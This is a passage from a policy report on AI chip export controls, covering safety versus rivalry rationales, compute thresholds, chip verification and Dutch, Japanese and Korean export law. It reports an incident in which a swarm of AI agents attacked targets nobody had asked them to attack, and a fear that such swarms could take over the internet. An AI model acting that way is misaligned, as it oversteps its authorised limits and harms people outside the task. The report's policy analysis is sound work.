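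Belfield proposes turning this regime into a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that lack international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check whether countries meet them. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that pass. A country that failed could comply later and have its access reassessed.

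Chips suit this purpose because they become outdated quickly. A country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long, so the agency's members would keep their leverage after each sale. The agreement would also need only a handful of governments, since the chokepoints in chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Belfield thinks the allies have joined the controls so far because of concern about China and the politics of their alliance with Washington, which matches the Dutch record. He expects other reasons to develop. A government that regulates frontier AI at home would not want an unsafe foreign model to harm its people or a lightly regulated "compute haven" to undercut its companies. Both reasons depend on the ally first adopting serious rules for frontier AI.

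His plan is less neutral than the treaty it copies. He thinks the agency would probably start with US allies and without China, partly because China objects to the existing controls. He also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together. China could regain access to advanced chips, but it would have to meet standards that its rivals had written.

### How these differ from the rivalry rationale

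The case against China concerns who would hold the power that AI brings. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) recommended that the United States and its allies keep as large a lead as possible in AI and in the science and manufacturing that AI could transform. Anthropic made a similar case in *2028* (May 2026), warning that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to repress citizens on a new scale and to shift the balance of power among nations.

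| | Rivalry | Misuse | Loss of control | Leverage for an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is restricted?** | China and firms that supply it | Likely attackers, and countries whose developers might arm them | Every frontier developer, including American ones | Countries that have not accepted oversight |
| **What counts as success?** | The United States and its allies stay ahead | No attacker gets a dangerous capability | Nobody builds an uncontrollable system | Major powers join and comply |
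| **When do the controls end?** | When China stops being a threat, or can make the chips itself | When safeguards or defences make the capability much less dangerous | When developers can show that more capable AI is safe | For each country, when it passes inspection |
| **What could China do to have them lifted?** | Little within AI policy, though it might offer concessions elsewhere | Secure its models and stop releasing dangerous ones | Help solve the safety problem, but not win an exemption for itself | Join and admit inspectors |

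The versions overlap more in practice than in the table. If a Chinese government with powerful AI counts as a dangerous actor, the misuse version becomes the same as the rivalry rationale. Belfield comes close to this when he describes the current controls as curbing misuse of AI "especially by non-allied states".

The last row shows most clearly which argument a government is using. If Dutch officials restricted ASML's machines because of unsafe AI, they should be able to tell China what would make its AI safe enough to lift the restrictions. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has no such condition to offer, since a Chinese laboratory with excellent safety practices would still be a competitor, and might be a stronger one.

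### What the industry asked for in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development. The signatories didn't call for an immediate slowdown or mention chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing in statements to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

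In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited faster progress from using AI to build AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

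On chips, however, Amodei's argument was about rivalry with China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. His reason was that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His July letter had likewise put military power and repression first, and treated cyber and biological attacks as a secondary concern.

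Amodei (2026) kept this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The best-known industry plan for slowing AI thus limits American laboratories for safety reasons and Chinese ones mainly for strategic reasons. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limiting Chinese laboratories. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan cites, noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models.

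### Do controls make the race more dangerous?

Critics object that a country can't restrict a rival's chips and expect the rival to slow down with it, because the restrictions give China a reason to hurry, build its own supply chain and distrust safety talks. KNBA reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing.

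Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay fits the objection. The commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". But this is weak evidence about motives, since the Chinese government would dislike the controls whatever the reason given for them. Even if there were no controls, China would probably still want its own advanced chips, though less urgently.

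A more formal version of the objection comes from a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The policy analyst Aditya Sinha describes it in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Four situations can result:

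- in "Safe Harmony", both players pause;
- in "Preemption", both race;
- in "Trust", both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't;
- in "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Sinha thinks Amodei's plan assumes Subversion and relies on export controls to keep the laggard from catching up. But in the model, as Sinha reports it, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. This is a good argument against expecting controls to make China cautious. It is a weaker argument against using them to slow China down, because a laggard short of chips may be unable to sprint even if it still wants to.

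The core of the reply to the objection is that a lead gives companies time to be cautious. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that American companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). If China were further behind, American companies could spend longer on safety.

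The reply is sound in principle, but the available lead looks too short. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is between a quarter and half of the time Amodei wants. Controls might lengthen the lead, but China has steadily narrowed the gap despite them, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. An American slowdown might also shorten the lead less than expected. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

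A lead also improves safety only if the developers who hold it use it to be more cautious. In September, President Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, KNBA reports. If American developers use the time to build more capable systems as fast as they can, the controls may still help the United States stay ahead of China, but they do little to prevent a loss of control over AI. The Dutch government can keep ASML's best machines out of China, but it can't make American laboratories slow down in return.

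## Which chip restrictions could a catastrophic-risk argument justify?

A government that accepted the safety argument would still have to decide which goods it covers. Allied controls range from finished AI processors to machines that also make ordinary memory, and a reason for restricting one may not hold for the other. Four questions help to sort them:

- Does the item matter for building dangerous AI?
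- Would restricting it change who can build such AI, or how soon?
- Is the harm to ordinary uses small enough for the risk it removes?
- Could the same rule apply to any destination, including an ally?

A rule can pass the last test and still treat countries differently, but only because of something they do, such as refusing inspections.

| Item | Matters for dangerous AI? | Changes who can build it? | Harm to ordinary uses | Fits any destination? | Safety case |
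|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Yes | Yes, for large training runs | Moderate | Yes | Strong |
| HBM | Yes | Yes, while few firms make it | Low | Yes | Strong |
| EUV machines | Yes, for the best chips | Yes, probably for a decade or more | Moderate | Yes, if fabs accept monitoring | Strong |
| Immersion DUV machines | Yes, at some fabs | Slowly, since China has hundreds | High | Only as a licence with conditions | Weak for a ban, fair for inspected sales |
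| Servicing of installed machines | Yes, at some fabs | Perhaps within a year | Depends on the fab | Yes | Fair, at fabs that make AI chips |
| Remote rental of computing | Yes | Yes, at once | Low, if limited to very large jobs | Yes | Strong |
| Design software | Indirectly | Little | High | Yes | Weak |
| Chips of 28 nanometres and older | Hardly | No | Very high | Yes, but with no benefit | None |

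### Accelerators, memory and EUV machines

A catastrophic-risk argument most easily justifies restrictions on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them. Scientists and banks also use powerful chips, for instance to simulate molecules or model markets, but a licence requirement can apply only to large orders and exempt a university's smaller purchase.

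The case for restricting HBM is at least as good, because AI processors are its main use. But the restriction would be less effective if China could make its own. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new Washington think tank, said in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that the DUV machines China can still import are good enough to make HBM2E, an older version, and perhaps some of the newer HBM3.

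EUV machines make chips for phones as well as for AI. But the Dutch government has refused to license them for China since 2019, so continuing to refuse does little new harm to ordinary buyers. The restriction's effect should also last. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to predict that China will have EUV machines in large-scale commercial use only in the late 2030s. A version of the Dutch rule that didn't single out China would require every buyer, including TSMC and Samsung, to let monitors track where its AI chips go.

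### How many chips does a dangerous model need?

Limits on accelerators prevent a dangerous model only if training it takes more of them than a restricted developer can get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, and in July 2026 it still called this the largest known training run. The closed models released in 2026 seem to have no public compute estimates, so some may have used more.

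Suppose that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend much of that time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of their top speed. The work one chip does is then:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 145,000 chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102,500 chips running for 100 days. The estimate of 145,000 is therefore about the right size, though perhaps too high. Epoch warns that its figures rest on vague public statements from xAI.

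If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two years later the same result takes a ninth of the computing, about 16,000 chips or 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that required a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or for orders of more than 20,000 chips, would have covered the first developer but would miss one who trained an equally capable model two years later.

Estimates of the actual rate vary enormously, and the result depends heavily on it:

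| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Time until the run falls below 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 45,000 | 2.8 years |
| 3 times | 16,000 | 1.5 years |
| 6.3 times | 3,600 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 40 | 5 months |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study's central estimate is that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 1.8 and 6.3 rows are the ends of the study's 95 percent confidence interval, and the 60 is the top of Barnett's range.

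The estimates vary partly because researchers can't observe efficiency directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it by finding later models that match an earlier one's estimated capability with less computing, then fitting a line through them, sometimes with as few as three models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains also depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by today's standards, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, while another estimate put the overall gain for the same period at 22,000-fold. Most of the gain the paper measured came from one change, the move to the "transformer" design that language models now use. The 40-chip result is therefore best read as a warning about extreme assumptions, and a ninefold fall in two years, from one large run to another, is much more believable.

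As algorithms improve, developers can train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss some of them. A regulator could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary developers. Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year, and so burdens more companies, because developers keep using more computing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 165 would exceed 10²⁵, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

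Tighter chip limits also wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on computing would slow it dramatically. Export controls on hardware therefore can't replace research limits like those in the MIRI draft.

Still, developers need chips for experiments as well as the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI probably used more computing in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller. A laboratory with 16,000 chips might be able to repeat a published method but not to run the experiments needed to discover it.

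Chip controls can keep a country behind a moving frontier, but they can't keep it below a given level of capability for long. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in two years would need the equivalent of 3.6 million of the chips in the example. China has computing equal to about one million H100s and the United States more than 30 million, according to rough estimates in ChinaTalk's October interview with Brown. China could therefore repeat a Grok 4-sized run with about a seventh of its stock, but its whole stock would be too small for the larger one.

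### Why immersion DUV machines are the hard case

The same immersion DUV machine can print AI processors or car chips. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a Washington think tank, told Congress that China depends on these machines for all its advanced AI chips and the HBM those chips need. But China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go mainly into cars and consumer electronics (Hindustan Times, *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, December 2026).

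CTS, which wants a ban, counts 343 immersion machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 are versions of the NXT:1980i, an older model that the Dutch government can still license for China. CTS estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* finds the total plausible but cautions that the yearly numbers can't be derived from ASML's accounts, and that outsiders don't know how many machines are running. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* also found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China.

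Making AI chips on DUV machines is wasteful. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) explains that a modern 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each on a DUV machine. By its estimate, Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. More exposures also increase the chance of error. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times' source that about 40 percent of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the American Enterprise Institute cites yields as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's. These are outsiders' estimates for different processes.

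Even so, China has more lithography capacity than it needs for its present output of AI chips. The Russian trade report *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026) cites a CTS estimate that a single NXT:1980i, with enough supporting equipment, could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-class chips a year. At that rate, eight machines would cover the 800,000 Ascend-class processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025. Brown lists etching and deposition tools among the other constraints on Chinese production.

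A ban on new DUV machines would matter mainly in the 2030s. Brown's team estimated how many AI chips China could make if lithography were its only limit. With its present machines, China would make roughly a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if it used the machines for nothing else. If it kept importing machines at its 2024 and 2025 rate, it might approach parity in ten years under some assumptions.

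That difference matters a lot to anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but much less for preventing a catastrophe. Suppose that Chinese developers always trained with a tenth of the computing power American ones used, that frontier computing power grew fivefold a year, and that algorithms became three times as efficient each year for everyone. Effective computing power at the frontier would then grow 15-fold a year. A tenfold disadvantage would put Chinese developers about ten months behind, which would delay a dangerous Chinese model but not prevent it.

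But a ban on new DUV machines would do broad harm to ordinary chip production. China could not expand its output of 28-nanometre chips, and the supply of older memory chips would suffer. Nor could the ban apply equally to every country, because fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States need immersion DUV machines too, and refusing them to everyone would damage chipmaking everywhere. The Tom's Hardware report *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the MATCH Act's ban as covering every buyer in China, which makes it a measure against a rival country in form as well as in purpose.

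One compromise is to sell chipmaking machines only for making ordinary chips. The Dutch government has tried this with the NXT:1980i, but the Foundation for American Innovation says that Chinese firms then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines. The American Enterprise Institute concludes that governments should judge a machine by what it can make, regardless of the use the buyer declares. That would close the loophole, but it would also restrict the production of car chips, because machines that can make AI chips can make those too.

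A safety-minded government could instead make inspection a condition of selling DUV machines to any country. Inspectors would visit the fab to check that the machine was still there and see what it was making. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) cites a judgement that fab inspections need some further research but no fundamentally new technology. China might well refuse, and inspectors could not check the several hundred machines already there without its consent. Even so, inspection is the most that a catastrophic-risk argument can justify for DUV sales without relying on the rivalry rationale.

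The Netherlands would have some time to try it. China has begun early production of its own immersion machines, with about 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. The Chinese machines still rely on critical foreign parts, especially from Japan. AI Futures Project expects Chinese machines good enough to make 7-nanometre chips to reach large-scale use around the mid-2030s. ASML is the only real precedent for that forecast, and Chinese engineers can learn from its published work and from dismantled ASML machines.

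### Servicing the machines already in China

Limits on servicing chipmaking machines apply even to machines that China already owns. They suit a safety argument better than a ban on sales does, because a government can block servicing at a fab that makes AI chips while allowing it at one that makes chips for washing machines. The MATCH Act similarly limits service, parts and technical support at the facilities of five named Chinese companies. A target-neutral version would specify a kind of production instead of naming companies.

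How much this would achieve is uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and a Center for a New American Security report, as summarised by TrendForce, suggests that China's fleet would degrade sharply within a year without ASML. But ChinaTalk's June analysis of the bill notes that ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese and could keep repairing the machines for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace. For example, the light-source lasers wear out and come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, although a Beijing firm might eventually supply them.

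Parts are therefore a better target than labour, and controlling them would require Japanese cooperation. A servicing ban could also speed up Chinese development. A lithography expert quoted under a pseudonym in the Hindustan Times article thinks a Chinese toolmaker would probably get the machines after such a ban, and could then take them apart and hire ASML's local staff. A servicing ban also would not affect finished chips, which would still be used to train and run models.

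### Rented computing, design software and old chips

A developer that can't buy accelerators can rent them over the internet. According to ChinaTalk's October interview, Chinese users can access almost a million H100-equivalents in South-East Asian data centres, roughly as many as there are inside China. A safety rule that covered sales but not rental would leave this route open.

Rented chips are also easier to control than exported ones, because a cloud company can suspend a customer the same day, while a seller has little control over a chip once it is abroad. Ansari rates this kind of access control as usable now. Providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and flag those nearing a threshold, without looking at their code or data. Software can also detect AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has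 systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Customers could also split a job among several providers or move to a country that doesn't check, so the main suppliers would need similar rules.

The safety argument for restricting chip design software is weaker. Engineers use it to lay out almost every modern chip, including those in cars and medical devices, so a general restriction would harm many industries. It would also have less effect than a limit on hardware, since firms can copy software and keep using versions they already have. Only a narrow control on features needed to design the most powerful AI chips would be proportionate.

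There is practically no safety case for restricting chips made with 28-nanometre or older processes. Developers don't train frontier models on them, and restricting them would hurt the makers of cars and appliances. A government might worry about these chips for other reasons, such as depending on China for supply, but those reasons are unrelated to catastrophic risk from AI.

### Where misuse and loss of control point to different rules

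If the worry is misuse, a licensing officer would want to know who will use the computing power and how well they guard their models. Limits on hardware do little once a dangerous model is public. Barnett notes that a frontier model can run on a cluster of only a few chips, and that the files of the leading open models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The misuse version of the argument therefore supports limits on developers who release dangerous models and identity checks on people who rent computing power, but it gives no reason to restrict a well-secured laboratory in an allied country.

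The loss-of-control version makes no exception for the United States or its allies, and the United States has most of the computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that it has enough for about 200 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, while the computing power inside China is enough for about seven. A rule that covered only China would leave almost all of the danger, so the same licence conditions would have to cover chips for data centres in Texas, the Netherlands or South Korea.

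The misuse and loss-of-control arguments can justify different restrictions on the same EUV machine. Under the misuse argument, the Dutch government could allow its unrestricted sale to TSMC, provided that TSMC's customers kept their models secure. The loss-of-control argument might require the government to limit how many AI chips the machine made, because TSMC's customers train the largest models and are therefore the main concern. Export controls alone would not be enough, because a licence applies when goods cross a border, and a chip that an American fab makes for an American data centre may never cross one. The United States would have to limit its own developers by domestic law.

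### Checking chips instead of refusing them

Governments could also allow chip sales on the condition that they can check where the chips are and what they are used for. This would harm ordinary users less than refusing a sale, and the same condition could apply in every country.

Location checks are the most practical version for now. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance. Several servers can narrow down its location. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could support it.

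A location check can show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not what it is computing or who is renting it. Someone could also try to fool the system with dedicated relay equipment, although Ansari considers this mostly a theoretical concern at scale. For the loss-of-control version of the argument, location hardly matters, because the dangerous training run could take place exactly where the buyer said the chip would be.

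Checks on use are much less mature:

- A meter on the chip could count its operations. The H100 already has counters, but they exist for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.
- Secure hardware could certify what a chip has run. Present versions don't work across many chips at once, while frontier training uses thousands.
- Limits on the connections between chips could prevent large clusters. Developers are getting better at training over ordinary internet links, however, and have reached models of up to 10 billion parameters that way.
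- A chip could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. Ansari thinks that the technology needs more research and that many states would reject so much power in one government's hands.

The last objection applies to allies too, since a Dutch or Korean data centre might depend on Washington's permission to keep running. Some designs would instead require approval from a majority of several governments.

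On-chip meters designed for huge clusters could also plausibly arrive too late for the models they were meant to catch. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that four more years would pass before enough chips had them, which makes five and a half to eight years in total. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year until then, the run that takes 145,000 chips today would take about 340 after five and a half years and 22 after eight, though the evidence that small runs gain less from better algorithms makes the figure of 22 doubtful. Governments could start physical inspections of data centres now, although these are slower and more intrusive.

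All the on-chip methods also need the manufacturer's cooperation. Nvidia could build location checks into every accelerator it sells, but Huawei would have no reason to do the same unless China had joined an agreement. Better verification could therefore remove the need to block many accelerator sales, but the allies would still face the harder question of which chipmaking machines to sell.

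## Would Dutch, Japanese and Korean law allow export controls based on AI safety?

Dutch, Japanese and Korean law would probably allow export controls based on AI safety for chipmaking equipment that is already on a control list, but mostly not for unlisted goods or an engineer's help. All three countries let the government restrict listed goods for reasons of peace or security, which are broad enough to cover at least some AI disasters. Their other controls mostly depend on whether somebody intends to make weapons, and a laboratory that loses control of an AI model has no such intent. No court in the EU, Japan or South Korea appears to have ruled on the question, so any answer is a prediction based on the wording of the laws and older cases.

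A hypothetical case makes the laws easier to compare. A civilian laboratory in Canada orders a chipmaking tool that is on the exporting country's control list. The laboratory runs a small fab for its own AI chips and will use the chips to train a model more capable than any existing one. It has no military customers or ties to China, and it guards its models well. The exporting government wants to refuse the licence only because it fears that the laboratory will lose control of the model.

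### The Netherlands

The Dutch rules rest on the EU's law on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) lets a member state ban exports of dual-use items that are not on the EU's common list, or require a licence for them. The state's reason must be "public security, including the prevention of acts of terrorism" or "human rights considerations". The item therefore needs a possible military use, which chipmaking machines have, but the reason for restricting it doesn't have to be military.

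The Dutch Strategic Goods Decree gives the trade minister the power to impose export controls, which the minister used for the 2023 regulation on chipmaking equipment. Exporters apply for licences through customs, and the minister decides. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy, and change the list of controlled goods by ministerial regulation. In the regulation's explanatory note in the Staatscourant, the ministry counted international peace and stability as part of public security.

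The EU's Court of Justice has read the term similarly. In *Werner* (1995), a German company challenged the refusal of a licence to export a furnace to Libya. The Court held that public security includes a country's external security, and that a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the "peaceful coexistence of nations" can affect that security. In *Leifer*, decided the same day, German prosecutors had charged businessmen over unlicensed exports of chemical plant and products to Iraq. The Court gave national authorities some discretion over what security requires, but said their measures must be proportionate.

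Under these rulings, it hardly matters that the accident would start abroad. The furnace was going to Libya, and a runaway model in Canada could reach Dutch computers within seconds. An AI accident differs more in the kind of danger, because both cases were about goods that could help to make weapons. But in *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case about expelling a convicted drug dealer, the Court said that threats to essential public services and to the "survival of the population" can affect public security. An AI system that disabled hospitals or killed large numbers of people would fit that description, whether or not anyone meant it to.

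A Dutch minister would still need evidence. In *Xella* (2023), the Court ruled that Hungary could not block a foreign-owned company from buying a gravel quarry, because the supply of gravel did not involve a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Both *Xella* and *Tsakouridis* concerned free movement inside the EU, where judges tend to interpret exceptions strictly, so a government restricting exports might get more leeway. In the health case *Pfizer* (2002), a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although the science was uncertain, but added that authorities can't act on a purely hypothetical risk.

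In the Canadian laboratory's case, a survey in which AI researchers say they fear human extinction would be weak evidence for a refusal. Failed safety tests at the laboratory, or an earlier incident in which its models attacked outside computers, would be much stronger. With evidence of that kind, a refusal would probably be lawful.

Article 9 would also require the Dutch government to notify the European Commission and the other member states of its "precise reasons" for a new control. A minister could try to argue that the undefined long-term security interests in the 2023 note cover AI accidents, but a new notification that explicitly cited such accidents would be easier to defend in court.

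The human rights ground adds little to the public security ground. The regulation links human rights mainly to surveillance, internal repression and violations of humanitarian law. A lawyer could argue that an AI catastrophe would violate the right to life, but public security is a simpler basis for the same controls.

### How the EU list and Article 10 change the Dutch case

The Dutch government has needed Article 9 for fewer machines since 15 November 2025, when the EU added many of the items on the Dutch lists to its common list. Every member state must now require a licence to export those items. Judging by the technical descriptions in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), ASML's newer immersion machines moved to the EU list, while the older 1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch one.

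For machines on the EU list, officials don't have to justify the licence requirement. When they judge an application, they can consider national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk that the buyer will pass the machine on. Those considerations are at least as broad as public security, so officials could use them to make an AI safety argument.

But a general EU authorisation lets exporters send most listed items to a few close partners, including Canada, without applying for an individual licence. If it covers the newer machine, the minister would have no application from ASML to refuse, and might find it easier to stop the older machine than the newer one. The law treats friendly countries as safe, which is reasonable for weapons but doesn't help against an accident in one of their laboratories.

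Article 10 lets other EU countries build on a Dutch listing. Suppose a German dealer wants to sell the laboratory a used 1980i. Once the Commission has published the Dutch list, Germany can require a licence by telling the dealer that the machine may be intended for "uses of concern" to public security or human rights. Those uses don't have to involve weapons, so Germany could treat the laboratory's intended training of the model as the use of concern.

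However, Article 10 doesn't automatically extend the Dutch control across the EU. Germany would have to know about the sale, share the Dutch concern and notify the exporter, and it could still grant the licence.

### Japan

Japan's chip controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 allows the government to control goods whose export "is deemed to obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security", in the translation CSIS uses. Article 25 covers technology. The Cabinet sets the basic list by order, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) fills in the technical details and decides on licences. Japan used Article 48 in 2023 to control equipment that no multilateral regime covered, so it doesn't need other countries' agreement to act.

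"International peace and security" is harder to apply to an accident than "public security", because the phrase comes from the United Nations Charter and suggests war between states. But it has never been limited to war. In 2014 the UN Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused it. METI could argue that an AI system beyond anyone's control would be a comparable threat. A Japanese court would not have to follow the Security Council's usage, but METI could cite it as a respectable precedent.

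A Japanese court has also held the government to the wording of the Act. In the 1960s the government refused to let exporters send certain goods to a Japanese industrial fair in Beijing and Shanghai, because Japan belonged to COCOM, the Western arrangement for restricting trade with communist countries. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court found the refusal unlawful because the Act then allowed restrictions only for economic reasons, but it denied the exporters compensation. Parliament added peace and security as a ground for restricting exports in 1987, after Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers.

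If METI refused the Canadian order because of a possible accident, the exporter could similarly argue that the ministry was using the Act for a purpose parliament had not given it. The refusal would be easier to defend if METI had evidence that the model could help people make biological weapons, because preventing their spread is a traditional purpose of the Act. Japan also offers simpler licensing for exports to many friendly countries, so METI might first have to withdraw that treatment for the shipment.

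Japan's recent amendments to its export controls still focus on weapons. In January 2025 METI added 42 organisations to its list of buyers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, and Japanese officials told CSIS that they also planned a list of military buyers. In October 2025 Japan widened its catch-all controls for conventional weapons. None of these changes gives Japan a clearer legal basis for restricting exports because of the risk of AI accidents.

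### South Korea

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act offers two routes, and the less familiar one may suit an AI accident better.

Korea's trade and industry ministry usually controls exports by designating strategic items under Article 19, to maintain international peace and security and to protect national security. The national security purpose helps the case for controls based on AI safety, because a runaway AI system that threatened Korean infrastructure would fit it more naturally than it would fit Japan's wording.

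However, Article 19 makes it difficult for South Korea to add an item on its own. Until August 2024, the ministry could designate only items covered by the international export control regimes. Parliament then added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which CSIS thinks could cover a smaller agreement such as the one between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea would therefore need partners to list a new item for safety reasons. The Canadian order avoids this problem because the tool is already on the list, so the ministry would only have to justify refusing one licence.

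The other route is Article 5, which allows the minister to restrict or ban trade in special circumstances, including to protect human life, health and safety. This is the closest thing to an AI safety ground in any of the three countries' export laws, because it doesn't require a link to weapons or an adversary. It seems to have been written for dangerous products and natural resources, so using it to block the export of a chipmaking tool because of the AI a customer might later train would be novel. Since October 2026 the government has also had a wider power to restrict trade on national security grounds, which may offer a similar route.

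South Korea has a separate law to protect industrial technology. It covers 76 "national core technologies", according to CSIS, and companies need the ministry's approval to export them. The ministry also reviews foreign investments in companies that hold these technologies. Parliament tightened the law in 2023 and again in December 2024.

This law is in some ways broader than the export control system. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, wrote that Seoul had often used it to stop transfers to China that would have hurt Korean competitiveness, even when they had no direct link to weapons. Seoul could therefore use it to block know-how that the Canadian laboratory needed to run the tool. But the law protects technology because it is valuable to South Korea. If the government refused a transfer because the technology would be dangerous in someone else's hands, the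 refusal would be legally secure only if the ministry could show that the transfer would also harm Korean security or the Korean economy.

| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides on the Canadian order?** | The trade minister | METI | The trade and industry ministry |
| **On what ground?** | Public security | International peace and security | International peace, national security or, separately, human life and safety |
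| **Could it refuse because of a possible accident?** | Probably, with evidence about this laboratory | Arguably | Arguably, and most directly to protect human life |
| **Could it refuse because the model may help make bioweapons?** | Yes, with evidence | Probably | Probably |
| **What is the main obstacle?** | General permission for exports to close partners | A legal ground associated with war and weapons | No precedent for using the human-life clause this way |

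### Why servicing and unlisted goods are harder to control

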